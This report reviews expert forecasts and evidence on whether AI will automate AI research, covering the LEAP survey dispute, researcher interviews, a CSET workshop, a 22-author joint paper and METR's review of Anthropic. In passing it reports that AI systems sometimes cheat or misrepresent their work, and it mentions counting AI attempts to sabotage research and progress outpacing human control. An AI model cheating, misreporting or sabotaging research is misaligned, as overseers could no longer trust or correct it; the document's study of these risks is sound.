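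The panel's broader opinions have changed slowly. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the mean expert forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

### A disputed 23%

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, which is the most quoted LEAP figure on the speed of progress.

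The Institute had actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and titotal, another writer there, analysed it in detail. The Institute's main text, a footnote and the survey contained three different questions. A forecaster who believed there was a 23% chance of rapid progress might answer each as follows.

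| Question | Forecaster's further assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 86% if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35% |

The best answer to the last question also depends on the scoring. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is 35%, the average over both futures. If it penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely future. As titotal points out, few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many panelists answered each version.

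The Institute corrected its text, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the format on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question would then have no agreed answer to score forecasts against, but the Institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what they expect their peers to conclude. He also thought that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

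The panelists' beliefs can't be inferred from their answers, even though the argument about scoring is a good one. A person who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, and trusts the panel to recognise it, could give the same answer as a person who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding separate questions that the Institute can score. This would take the panel only a little more time.

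Bouchard also thinks the slow scenario is far too ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. Panelists who expected less than this had no suitable option, and reading about such robots under the label "slow" may have raised expectations for everything else. The Institute's correction doesn't address this objection, and later surveys use the same kinds of scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in Wave 10, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 if progress to 2030 was rapid, compared with about 2% recently. The forecasts in such waves are conditional on a scenario, so they avoid the confusion about votes, but they concern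 the consequences of rapid progress rather than whether automated research will cause it.

### How good are the forecasters?

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of their forecasts with what happened. On three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while the superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

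One miss on an event given a 20% chance would prove little, but four in the same direction are more worrying. If the results were independent, the experts' figures would imply only about a 0.2% chance of all four. Better language models drove all four results, so they were not independent, but the pattern still suggests that both groups were too cautious about benchmarks. The same participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious in general. Over the 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

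A different group did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts by the AI Digest, forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than LEAP's experts. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysis gives these results for the tests related to AI research:

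| Test | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

During the forecasting period, OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%, so some respondents had an easier task than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems. The forecasts were still close overall, and one was too high, so people who follow AI benchmarks closely do not always underestimate progress on them over the next year.

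AI's score on RE-Bench had passed the human baseline by the end of 2025, as the median respondent expected, but had not reached the score of 1.4 that the pilot's participants considered. Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate AI research, because the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

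The pilot's conditional answers show why raising every forecast of faster research to correct for past caution could be a mistake. If AI masters month-long projects sooner than the superforecasters expected, their answers justify raising the chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to about 18%. The experts' median would hardly change. A forecast much above 20% requires a different belief about how much such abilities speed up research, and forecasters' past accuracy in predicting test scores gives little evidence about that.

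## Interviews with 25 laboratory and academic researchers in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers to explain their views on how much AI will speed up AI research. Forecasting panels can show that people disagree about this, but they leave little room for reasons. The interviews, published in March 2026, included enough people at leading AI companies and at universities to allow a rough comparison between the two groups, which the smaller interview studies could not offer.

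### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Field, the first author, is a doctoral student at the University of Louisville who had already studied why experts disagree about AI risk. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security, funded the study. Some participants came through personal contacts, and people who know each other through such a programme probably take the risks of advanced AI more seriously than most researchers do.

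The interviewer had 14 core questions. Participants first described how they expected AI to speed up AI research. The interviewer then asked whether they expected an intelligence explosion, defined as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same even faster and better, until its abilities exceed human comprehension. Past a certain point, the process would no longer need people. Anyone who had not read *AI 2027* heard a short description of its scenario, in which AI starts the year doing research tasks under human direction and later improves itself faster than people can follow.

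The definition combines a feedback loop, a very fast pace and an outcome that nobody can understand, and a participant could easily accept the first and doubt the other two. The interviewer also asked whether participants were sceptical of any part of the idea, so most transcripts are likely to contain some scepticism.

### From coding help to the whole research cycle

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up coding under human supervision, then handles parts of the research itself, and finally runs the whole cycle from hypothesis to result. In the attention project, AI would first write the code for a fixed window, later choose the window size and the tests, and finally come up with the idea that most of the scores are unnecessary.

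*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, gives a test for the last phase, which is whether results improve when people stop overseeing the work. This is stricter than requiring full automation, because an AI system could complete a research cycle alone and still do it worse than a supervised system would.

Participants agreed less about how long the phases would last and whether they were separate. One frontier-laboratory researcher saw no sharp line between them and compared the change to a growing supply of labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating more and more of its AI development to AI but has no system that can design its own successor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that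 research there still advanced mainly with AI's assistance. Anthropic therefore seems to be somewhere in the first two phases.

### Producing ideas and judging them

Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out. They often expected having ideas to be harder for AI, as participants in Epoch AI's 2024 interviews had. Some called the missing ability creativity and others research taste. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same distinction in *Automating AI Research*. Clark thought that everything needed to automate the engineering was already in place, but that creative research ideas would depend on whether scaling trends continued.

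Two participants thought AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

A PhD student explained that this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance. A language model may do even worse, because it learns what is typical of its training data, and the best ideas are exceptions. Field adds that there is no set of correct answers to train on, since a hypothesis may turn out to be valuable only years later. By contrast, a developer can often find out within minutes whether code works.

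When excellent ideas are rare, even a good judge will approve mostly ordinary ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 ideas in 1,000 are excellent. A judge who is right 90% of the time about both excellent and ordinary ideas will approve 9 of the 10 excellent ones, along with 99 of the 990 others. The laboratory must then run 12 experiments for each excellent idea it finds. That is far fewer than the 100 it would need without a judge, but still expensive if each experiment is a large training run. With a judge who is right only two times in three, it would need about 50, so even weak judgement would be worth having.

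The argument has a gap, though. If experienced researchers can't recognise good ideas either, AI only has to meet a low standard to replace them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured that standard a few months before the interviews. They asked which of two ideas from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Groups of five experts judged 45 pairs in their own fields, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a literature search tool was right 64.4% of the time. Leading models without that training did no better than chance.

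The model's lead was seven pairs out of 45, so its size is uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, while a researcher choosing a project may think about it for weeks. But the result suggests that quick expert opinions on such ideas are of very little use, and that AI can learn from past results to do somewhat better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs and used it to train much smaller models.

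Newer models seem to have some of this ability without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine learning problems. They then ran each change and asked five models to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, always choosing the change Opus predicted would score highest would yield about 70% of the gain from always choosing the best change.

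All five models underestimated the large changes. Some of this is sensible caution, though Bansal and colleagues treat it as a weakness. A forecaster who can't be sure which ideas will work should predict moderate effects for all of them. With an R² of 0.49, a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions would rise by only 0.49 for every unit of actual change, and those of Opus 5.5 rose by 0.61.

The test was easier than a laboratory's real problem in two ways. The team had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, so the results may not carry over to training large models, where small experiments can give misleading results. Neither study tested ideas that might change the direction of the field, the kind the PhD student had in mind. For more ordinary ideas, AI's judgement already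 looks good enough to help decide which experiments to run first.

### Limits on the feedback loop

Participants mentioned a shortage of computing power in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Some considered the computing shortage an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more capacity, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. One participant thought data was the only obvious limit on how far self-improvement could go.

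A researcher at a frontier laboratory thought that before models could improve themselves, they would also have to be able to evaluate and rank their own answers, which they had only recently begun to do. Once they could, the researcher expected human time to stop being a major constraint on progress. Evaluating answers is easier than judging research ideas, because many answers can be checked quickly, unlike a research direction.

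These counts include everyone who mentioned a limit, whether or not they expected it to stop progress. In its November 2026 report, METR found no evidence of a major limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR had changed its mind about such limits several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, a year without such limits at one company would not show that a feedback loop could continue for long, which some participants doubted.

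Sixteen transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth. The most common reason, according to Field, was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough that gradual improvement won't bring. Different participants thought this breakthrough would have to come in memory, creativity, taste or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Few rejected the idea that AI could improve itself. Field writes in one passage that all but one participant accepted it, and in another that two clearly dismissed it. Most of the doubt was about how fast the improvements would come and whether they would build on one another.

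Twenty of the 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though recruitment through personal contacts may have raised this number. At least 11 of the 20 must also have expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. Eighteen participants thought automation would make other risks worse, and 17 feared that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response, but almost all favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reporting.

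### What would change their minds

In 22 transcripts, participants described milestones they expected to see or evidence that would change their view. Coding ability came up most often (eight times), followed by demonstrations of independent research (five times).

| Milestone | Who suggested it | Ability it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor at a Chinese university | Implementation |
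| AI completes tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours | Frontier-laboratory researcher | Long independent work |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Nonprofit researcher | Implementation and managing a training run |
| AI invents a new kind of post-training that works at a scale of 30 billion | PhD student | Ideation and experiment design |
| AI gets better at evaluating research ideas, including in fields it was not trained on | Researcher at a large technology company | Research taste |
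| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Nonprofit researcher | The combined effect on research |

The researcher who suggested the second milestone thought AI's time horizon would need about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, and assumed a doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would reach 40 hours in about 20 months, in spring 2027.

Most of the easily measured milestones concern coding and long tasks, but participants doubted AI's ability to generate research ideas most. An AI that wrote 10,000 perfect lines of code would impress many of them, but it would give a sceptic little evidence that the AI could choose a research direction. The fifth milestone is a much better test of the ability in dispute. Opus 5.5's results show partial progress towards it, though the test included only small machine learning problems.

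Field writes that AI has passed some of the milestones since the interviews. The example Field gives, top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came before the interviews began. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal results in July 2025, and one participant mentioned them as recent news. A better example is a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in 2026. It repeatedly changes the code for training a small model, runs the training, and keeps or discards the change.

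Whether AI has reached the last milestone in the table depends on what "ten times" refers to. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI has therefore passed the milestone if it refers to how productive researchers feel, but is still far from it if it refers to the speed of AI progress. The participant who suggested the milestone also wanted someone to measure the effect directly at a frontier company, which is roughly what METR tried to do.

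### Laboratories and universities

The interviewees were most clearly divided over the path to automated AI research. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Most researchers at frontier laboratories saw a fairly clear path of this kind. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. Former laboratory staff had mixed views.

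The division was not absolute, as a professor gave one of the most confident descriptions of the clear path, comparing AI research to a huge search through the settings and design choices that affect a model. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough computing power and effort. The PhD student who doubted this thought current models could pick "low-hanging-fruit" ideas but not invent a new paradigm. The two may have had different kinds of research in mind, because a search works best when the choices are known in advance.

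Laboratory staff tended to attribute the division to being closer to the evidence. One described watching models improve over several years while objections to further progress proved false. Laboratory researchers also discussed automated research regularly at work, and their leaders encouraged this. Some academics had hardly considered it, and one said most AI researchers never think about the problem.

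Sceptics argued that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and that the company has to impress investors instead of academic reviewers. These two factors could produce the same pattern of answers even if laboratory staff had seen nothing that academics had not.

Academics have incentives too. Participants described a culture in which criticism shows expertise, talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like "a crackpot", and unusual views might cost a group its funding. Part of the division could also be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, since participants who knew researchers in China, Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar scepticism there.

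Both explanations are probably partly right. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which gives some support to insiders who expected it. The interviews were anonymous, so laboratory staff had little reason to advertise to investors, though people can sincerely believe what suits their employer. But the gap between the employees' twelvefold estimate and METR's twofold one suggests that people who use AI every day can easily overestimate its contribution to overall progress.

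Outsiders still have few ways to check what laboratory staff see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Those are serious reasons, but without such evidence academics can't test the claim that they would change their minds if they saw what laboratory staff see.

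The subject has become more respectable in universities since the interviews. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICLR held a workshop on AI that improves itself, and Chan and colleagues' September paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

### One human coder and an AI model

Nobody repeated the first author's coding to check it. This matters most for broad categories such as "scepticism", where a second reader might have counted 12 or 20 transcripts.

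Claude's role in sorting the participants is also a concern. The example prompt that Field and colleagues published includes each participant's type of organisation. They adapted similar prompts for the other charts, so Claude may have been given the information that someone worked at a frontier laboratory when it classified whether that person saw a clear path. An AI model trained on public writing about AI may well associate laboratory staff with confidence, which could affect how it classifies an ambiguous transcript. Hiding the affiliations would have been easy and would have made the division more convincing. The quotations independently support the division but don't show how large it is.

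The groups are also small. Suppose six of the seven laboratory researchers and three of the nine academics had described a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. That calculation assumes a random sample, and this one was far from random. Participants thought their close colleagues held similar views, so recruiting people they recommended could bring in more who agreed with them.

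The study is also unclear about how many participants expect companies to keep their most capable AI internal. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expect companies to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for internal use. In the fuller results, only 20 people clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep their most capable models internal, four expected full public release, and six expected some mixture, such as selling a weaker version. Adding the mixed group to the ten gives 16, one short of the abstract's figure. The abstract may include people who expected a trend towards internal use without expecting companies to keep their best models entirely to themselves, so the two figures should not be treated as answers to the same question.

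The interviewers did not ask for a date or a probability in any of the 14 core questions. This was reasonable for a study of people's reasons, but without dates or probabilities, readers can't use later events to judge whether laboratory staff or academics predicted better. A few participants offered dates anyway. The PhD student who doubted that current models could produce groundbreaking ideas also expected AI to find ways to make pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, significantly more efficient "within the next one or two years", or by about September 2027.

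## The CSET workshop and the joint paper of September 2026

In July 2025, a month before Field and colleagues began their interviews, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people who disagreed about where automated AI research would lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings the following January. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance.

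### A day and a half behind closed doors

The participants were AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues name 20 people, counting the report's 14 authors and six participants who were unable to help write it. They include Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that makes the case for slower progress. Each side therefore had someone present who could object if its view was misrepresented.

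The organisers gathered views through discussion and had participants propose and rank signs of progress to watch. Toner and colleagues attribute opinions to "some", "several" or "most" attendees and give no counts or probabilities. Their report is a good guide to the arguments on each side, but it gives little indication of how many people accept them.

The tasks that participants said AI already did were mostly engineering. One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI took 30 minutes to do work that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Companies also used AI models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that once required human judgement.

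People who build a model know which jobs suit it, so the time they save on "well-chosen" jobs overstates the saving on the rest of their work. Toner and colleagues say a research scientist's tasks include prioritising ideas, designing experiments and allocating computing power, but none of the workshop's examples covers these.

### What happens to the tasks left to people

Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different mechanisms in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four of these mechanisms.

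| Model | Tasks left to people | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier (explosion) | Shrink towards nothing | AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times |
| Productivity multiplier (fizzle) | Also shrink | Levels off fairly early, because research yields too little for improvements to compound |
| Amdahl's law | Stay with people and become the limit | Manageable, with people closely involved |
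| Expanding pie | New ones keep appearing | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

An explosion requires that AI take over the remaining tasks and that the automated research yield enough progress. Progress could still fizzle even if AI did nearly all the research, so a perfect measure of how much research AI does would not show whether progress was about to take off.

The explosion and Amdahl models use the same arithmetic. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90% of the original working time, a hundredfold speedup 99%, and a thousandfold speedup 99.9%. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speedup depends on less than one hour in every hundred, so a small amount of work that is hard to automate is enough to make the two models' predictions differ.

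People who expect an explosion think such work will not stay hard to automate for long, because each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the next. Their opponents think the tasks AI is taking over are unusual because they are easy to specify and check. If so, fast progress on those tasks would only bring researchers to the next bottleneck sooner. Owen's interviewees made a similar distinction in 2024 between well-defined experiments and open-ended planning.

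### The same number in two laboratories

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. For example, at the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer.

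The share of code that AI writes raises the same problem. At Anthropic it had passed 90% by November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories have both reached 90% on projects that used to take 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of other work, and coding time has fallen in proportion. Next year, AI's share of the code rises to 99% in both. AI also takes over three-quarters of the other work in laboratory A, but none of it in laboratory B.

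| | Both laboratories today | A next year | B next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Hours of coding | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hours of other work | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Speedup compared with no AI | 2.2× | 9.4× | 2.5× |

Anyone who saw only the first row could not tell A from B. Even the speedup of 2.2 may be too high, because AI also produces code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. For this reason, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code. Suppose a project that once took 100 lines now has 300, of which AI wrote 270, and the 200 extra lines add no value. People still write 30 of the original 100 lines, so coding takes 18 hours instead of 6, and the speedup falls to 1.7.

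*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives another Anthropic figure that is just as ambiguous. In sessions with Anthropic's AI model Claude, about 80% of the time goes to waiting for human input. Sceptics can take this as proof that people limit the pace, while believers can point out that the sessions would run five times as fast if nobody had to answer. Which reading is right depends on what Claude is waiting for. Approving a command is easy to hand over to another AI system, but choosing between research directions may not be.

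Toner and colleagues are right about figures like these, but their claim is too strong if it means that evidence can't affect the debate. The best score on OSWorld, the test of simple computer use, nearly tripled during 2025. This supports those who had said that AI's trouble with mouse and keyboard was temporary. Sceptics can name another obstacle, but their position becomes less plausible each time AI overcomes one. The same applies to people who keep predicting an acceleration that doesn't come.

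METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a stronger test in November 2026. According to The Indian Express, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result changed some minds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the CSET report, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi adds that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump followed by the old pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Here the ambiguity came more from missing data than from incompatible assumptions.

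A doubling is consistent with both pictures, since laboratory B gets to 2.5 times without automating any of its other work. A fivefold speedup would be harder for sceptics to explain, because coding would have to have made up at least 80% of the original work. The comparison is rough, because benchmark scores also reflect growth in computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

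### Fourteen metrics, few of them decisive

In their March 2026 paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from company records. Some are about human oversight, such as the number of times AI systems try to sabotage research. Six others relate more directly to whether the remaining human tasks will shrink or become the bottleneck.

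| Metric | Could it separate the two pictures? |
|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as research priorities and large training runs | Yes, but staff may understate AI's part, and the metric doesn't show whether the decisions were good |
| Performance of AI alone compared with people working with AI | Yes, if the tests include choosing research ideas |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Shows whether progress is speeding up, but not why |
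| Share of researchers' time spent on each activity | Only together with the number of projects they finish |
| Computing's share of research spending | Hardly, since it also rises with larger training runs and dearer chips |
| Number of researchers | Only late, since people may become more valuable until AI takes over the last tasks |

The time shares can hide large differences in research speed. Next year, researchers in laboratory A will spend 94% of their time on work other than coding, almost the same as the 99% in laboratory B, although A finishes projects nearly four times as fast. The number of hours per finished project would show the difference. Hours are also becoming harder to record. In an update to its trial with software developers, METR (2026) called its time measurements unreliable for people who use several AI agents at once.

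Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results are hard to convert into a speed of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, and its author guesses that making everyone work five times as fast would be enough. A fourfold gain reported in a survey could therefore mean that a company is far from doubling its progress or close to it, depending on which estimate is right. Small samples add to the uncertainty. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and advised it to survey more people.

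Two indicators from the CSET workshop would measure the disputed work more directly. A company could compare the computing power it gives to AI-designed experiments with the amount it gives to human-designed ones, which would show how much its leaders trust AI's research taste. It could also record whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of tasks that AI can't do, as they would in the expanding pie model. Epoch AI suggests sorting companies' internal logs of AI use by task, with "deciding what experiment to run next" as one category. This would separate research taste from coding far better than the share of AI-written code does, but outsiders would depend on companies to publish the results.

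Even good metrics may give little warning of a sudden acceleration in research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate almost all research while a single human task, such as setting the overall direction, limited the pace of progress. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

### Twenty-two authors and a date in a note

In September 2026, Chan published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with a larger group that leans towards the faster scenario. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek, who works at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. The academics include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who helped found modern machine learning.

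According to the abstract, AI is "on track" to take over most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues are more cautious in the main text, where they expect "much more substantial automation" over the next few years and say that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". They think AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. The point about clear measures applies more to training efficiency than to choosing a research direction.

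The joint paper's only specific date for the tasks themselves is mid-2028, when "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate research projects lasting months. According to a note, this assumes that AI's time horizon will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. The projection depends heavily on that pace. If the 3.1-hour horizon that METR reported in May 2026 (at an 80% success rate) doubled every three months, it would reach between seven and eight working months by mid-2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about one working week. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also tidier than most research projects.

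Chan, Winter and colleagues also report that AI systems still sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They say that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They calculate that if AI did all the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided that returns to research stay high and no other bottleneck appears. They are less sure about bottlenecks. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

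The joint paper is a negotiated text that 22 people were willing to sign. They chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Someone who gives full automation within a few years a 10% chance and someone who gives it 70% could both agree that it "should be taken seriously". The signatures show that concern about an intelligence explosion extends beyond company staff to some of the most prominent academics in the field, but not how many of their colleagues would have declined to sign.

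## What laboratory staff already delegate, and how the predictions have fared

Company staff can say which tasks they already hand to AI, but they don't always judge accurately how much time it saves. Tests of AI agents in 2026 provide a separate check and also show how accurate some predictions from 2024 have been.

### Tasks that Anthropic's staff hand over and keep

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

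That answer is vague, partly because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, uses bands of 20 percentage points for questions about delegation. The lowest band includes both people who delegate nothing and people who delegate a day's work each week. Respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate" differently, with some counting only work that needs no checking and others including work that needs a quick look.

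Debugging was the most common daily use (55% of staff), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%). Staff said in interviews that they handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, dull or unimportant, and simple tasks outside their expertise. They kept for themselves high-level planning and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. Owen's interviewees had made nearly the same distinction between engineering and planning a year earlier. But Anthropic's staff also kept some of the coding, such as conceptually difficult research code, so ease of checking seems to have mattered as much as the type of task.

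The mix of work that staff delegated also changed during 2025. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that designing or planning code rose from 1% of use in February 2025 to 10% in August. These are shares, so they don't show how much planning staff delegated in total. Planning a program is also a much narrower task than deciding which experiment to run.

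Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about 16% of everything they did was extra. This extra work included exploratory research and things that were nice to have, such as interactive dashboards. If all of it had been worthless, a 50% gain in output would have been only a 26% gain in value.

The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. About half of the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest answered a direct message, to which 31% of recipients replied. Respondents also gave their names to an employer that sells the product. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the survey describes work that is now well out of date.

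### Sixteen opinions on replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic has also polled staff on whether a new model could do a whole job. Its safety policy set a threshold for models that could do everything a remote entry-level researcher at the company does. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company had planned to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, though some thought it would with powerful enough scaffolding.

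METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the question put to staff, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

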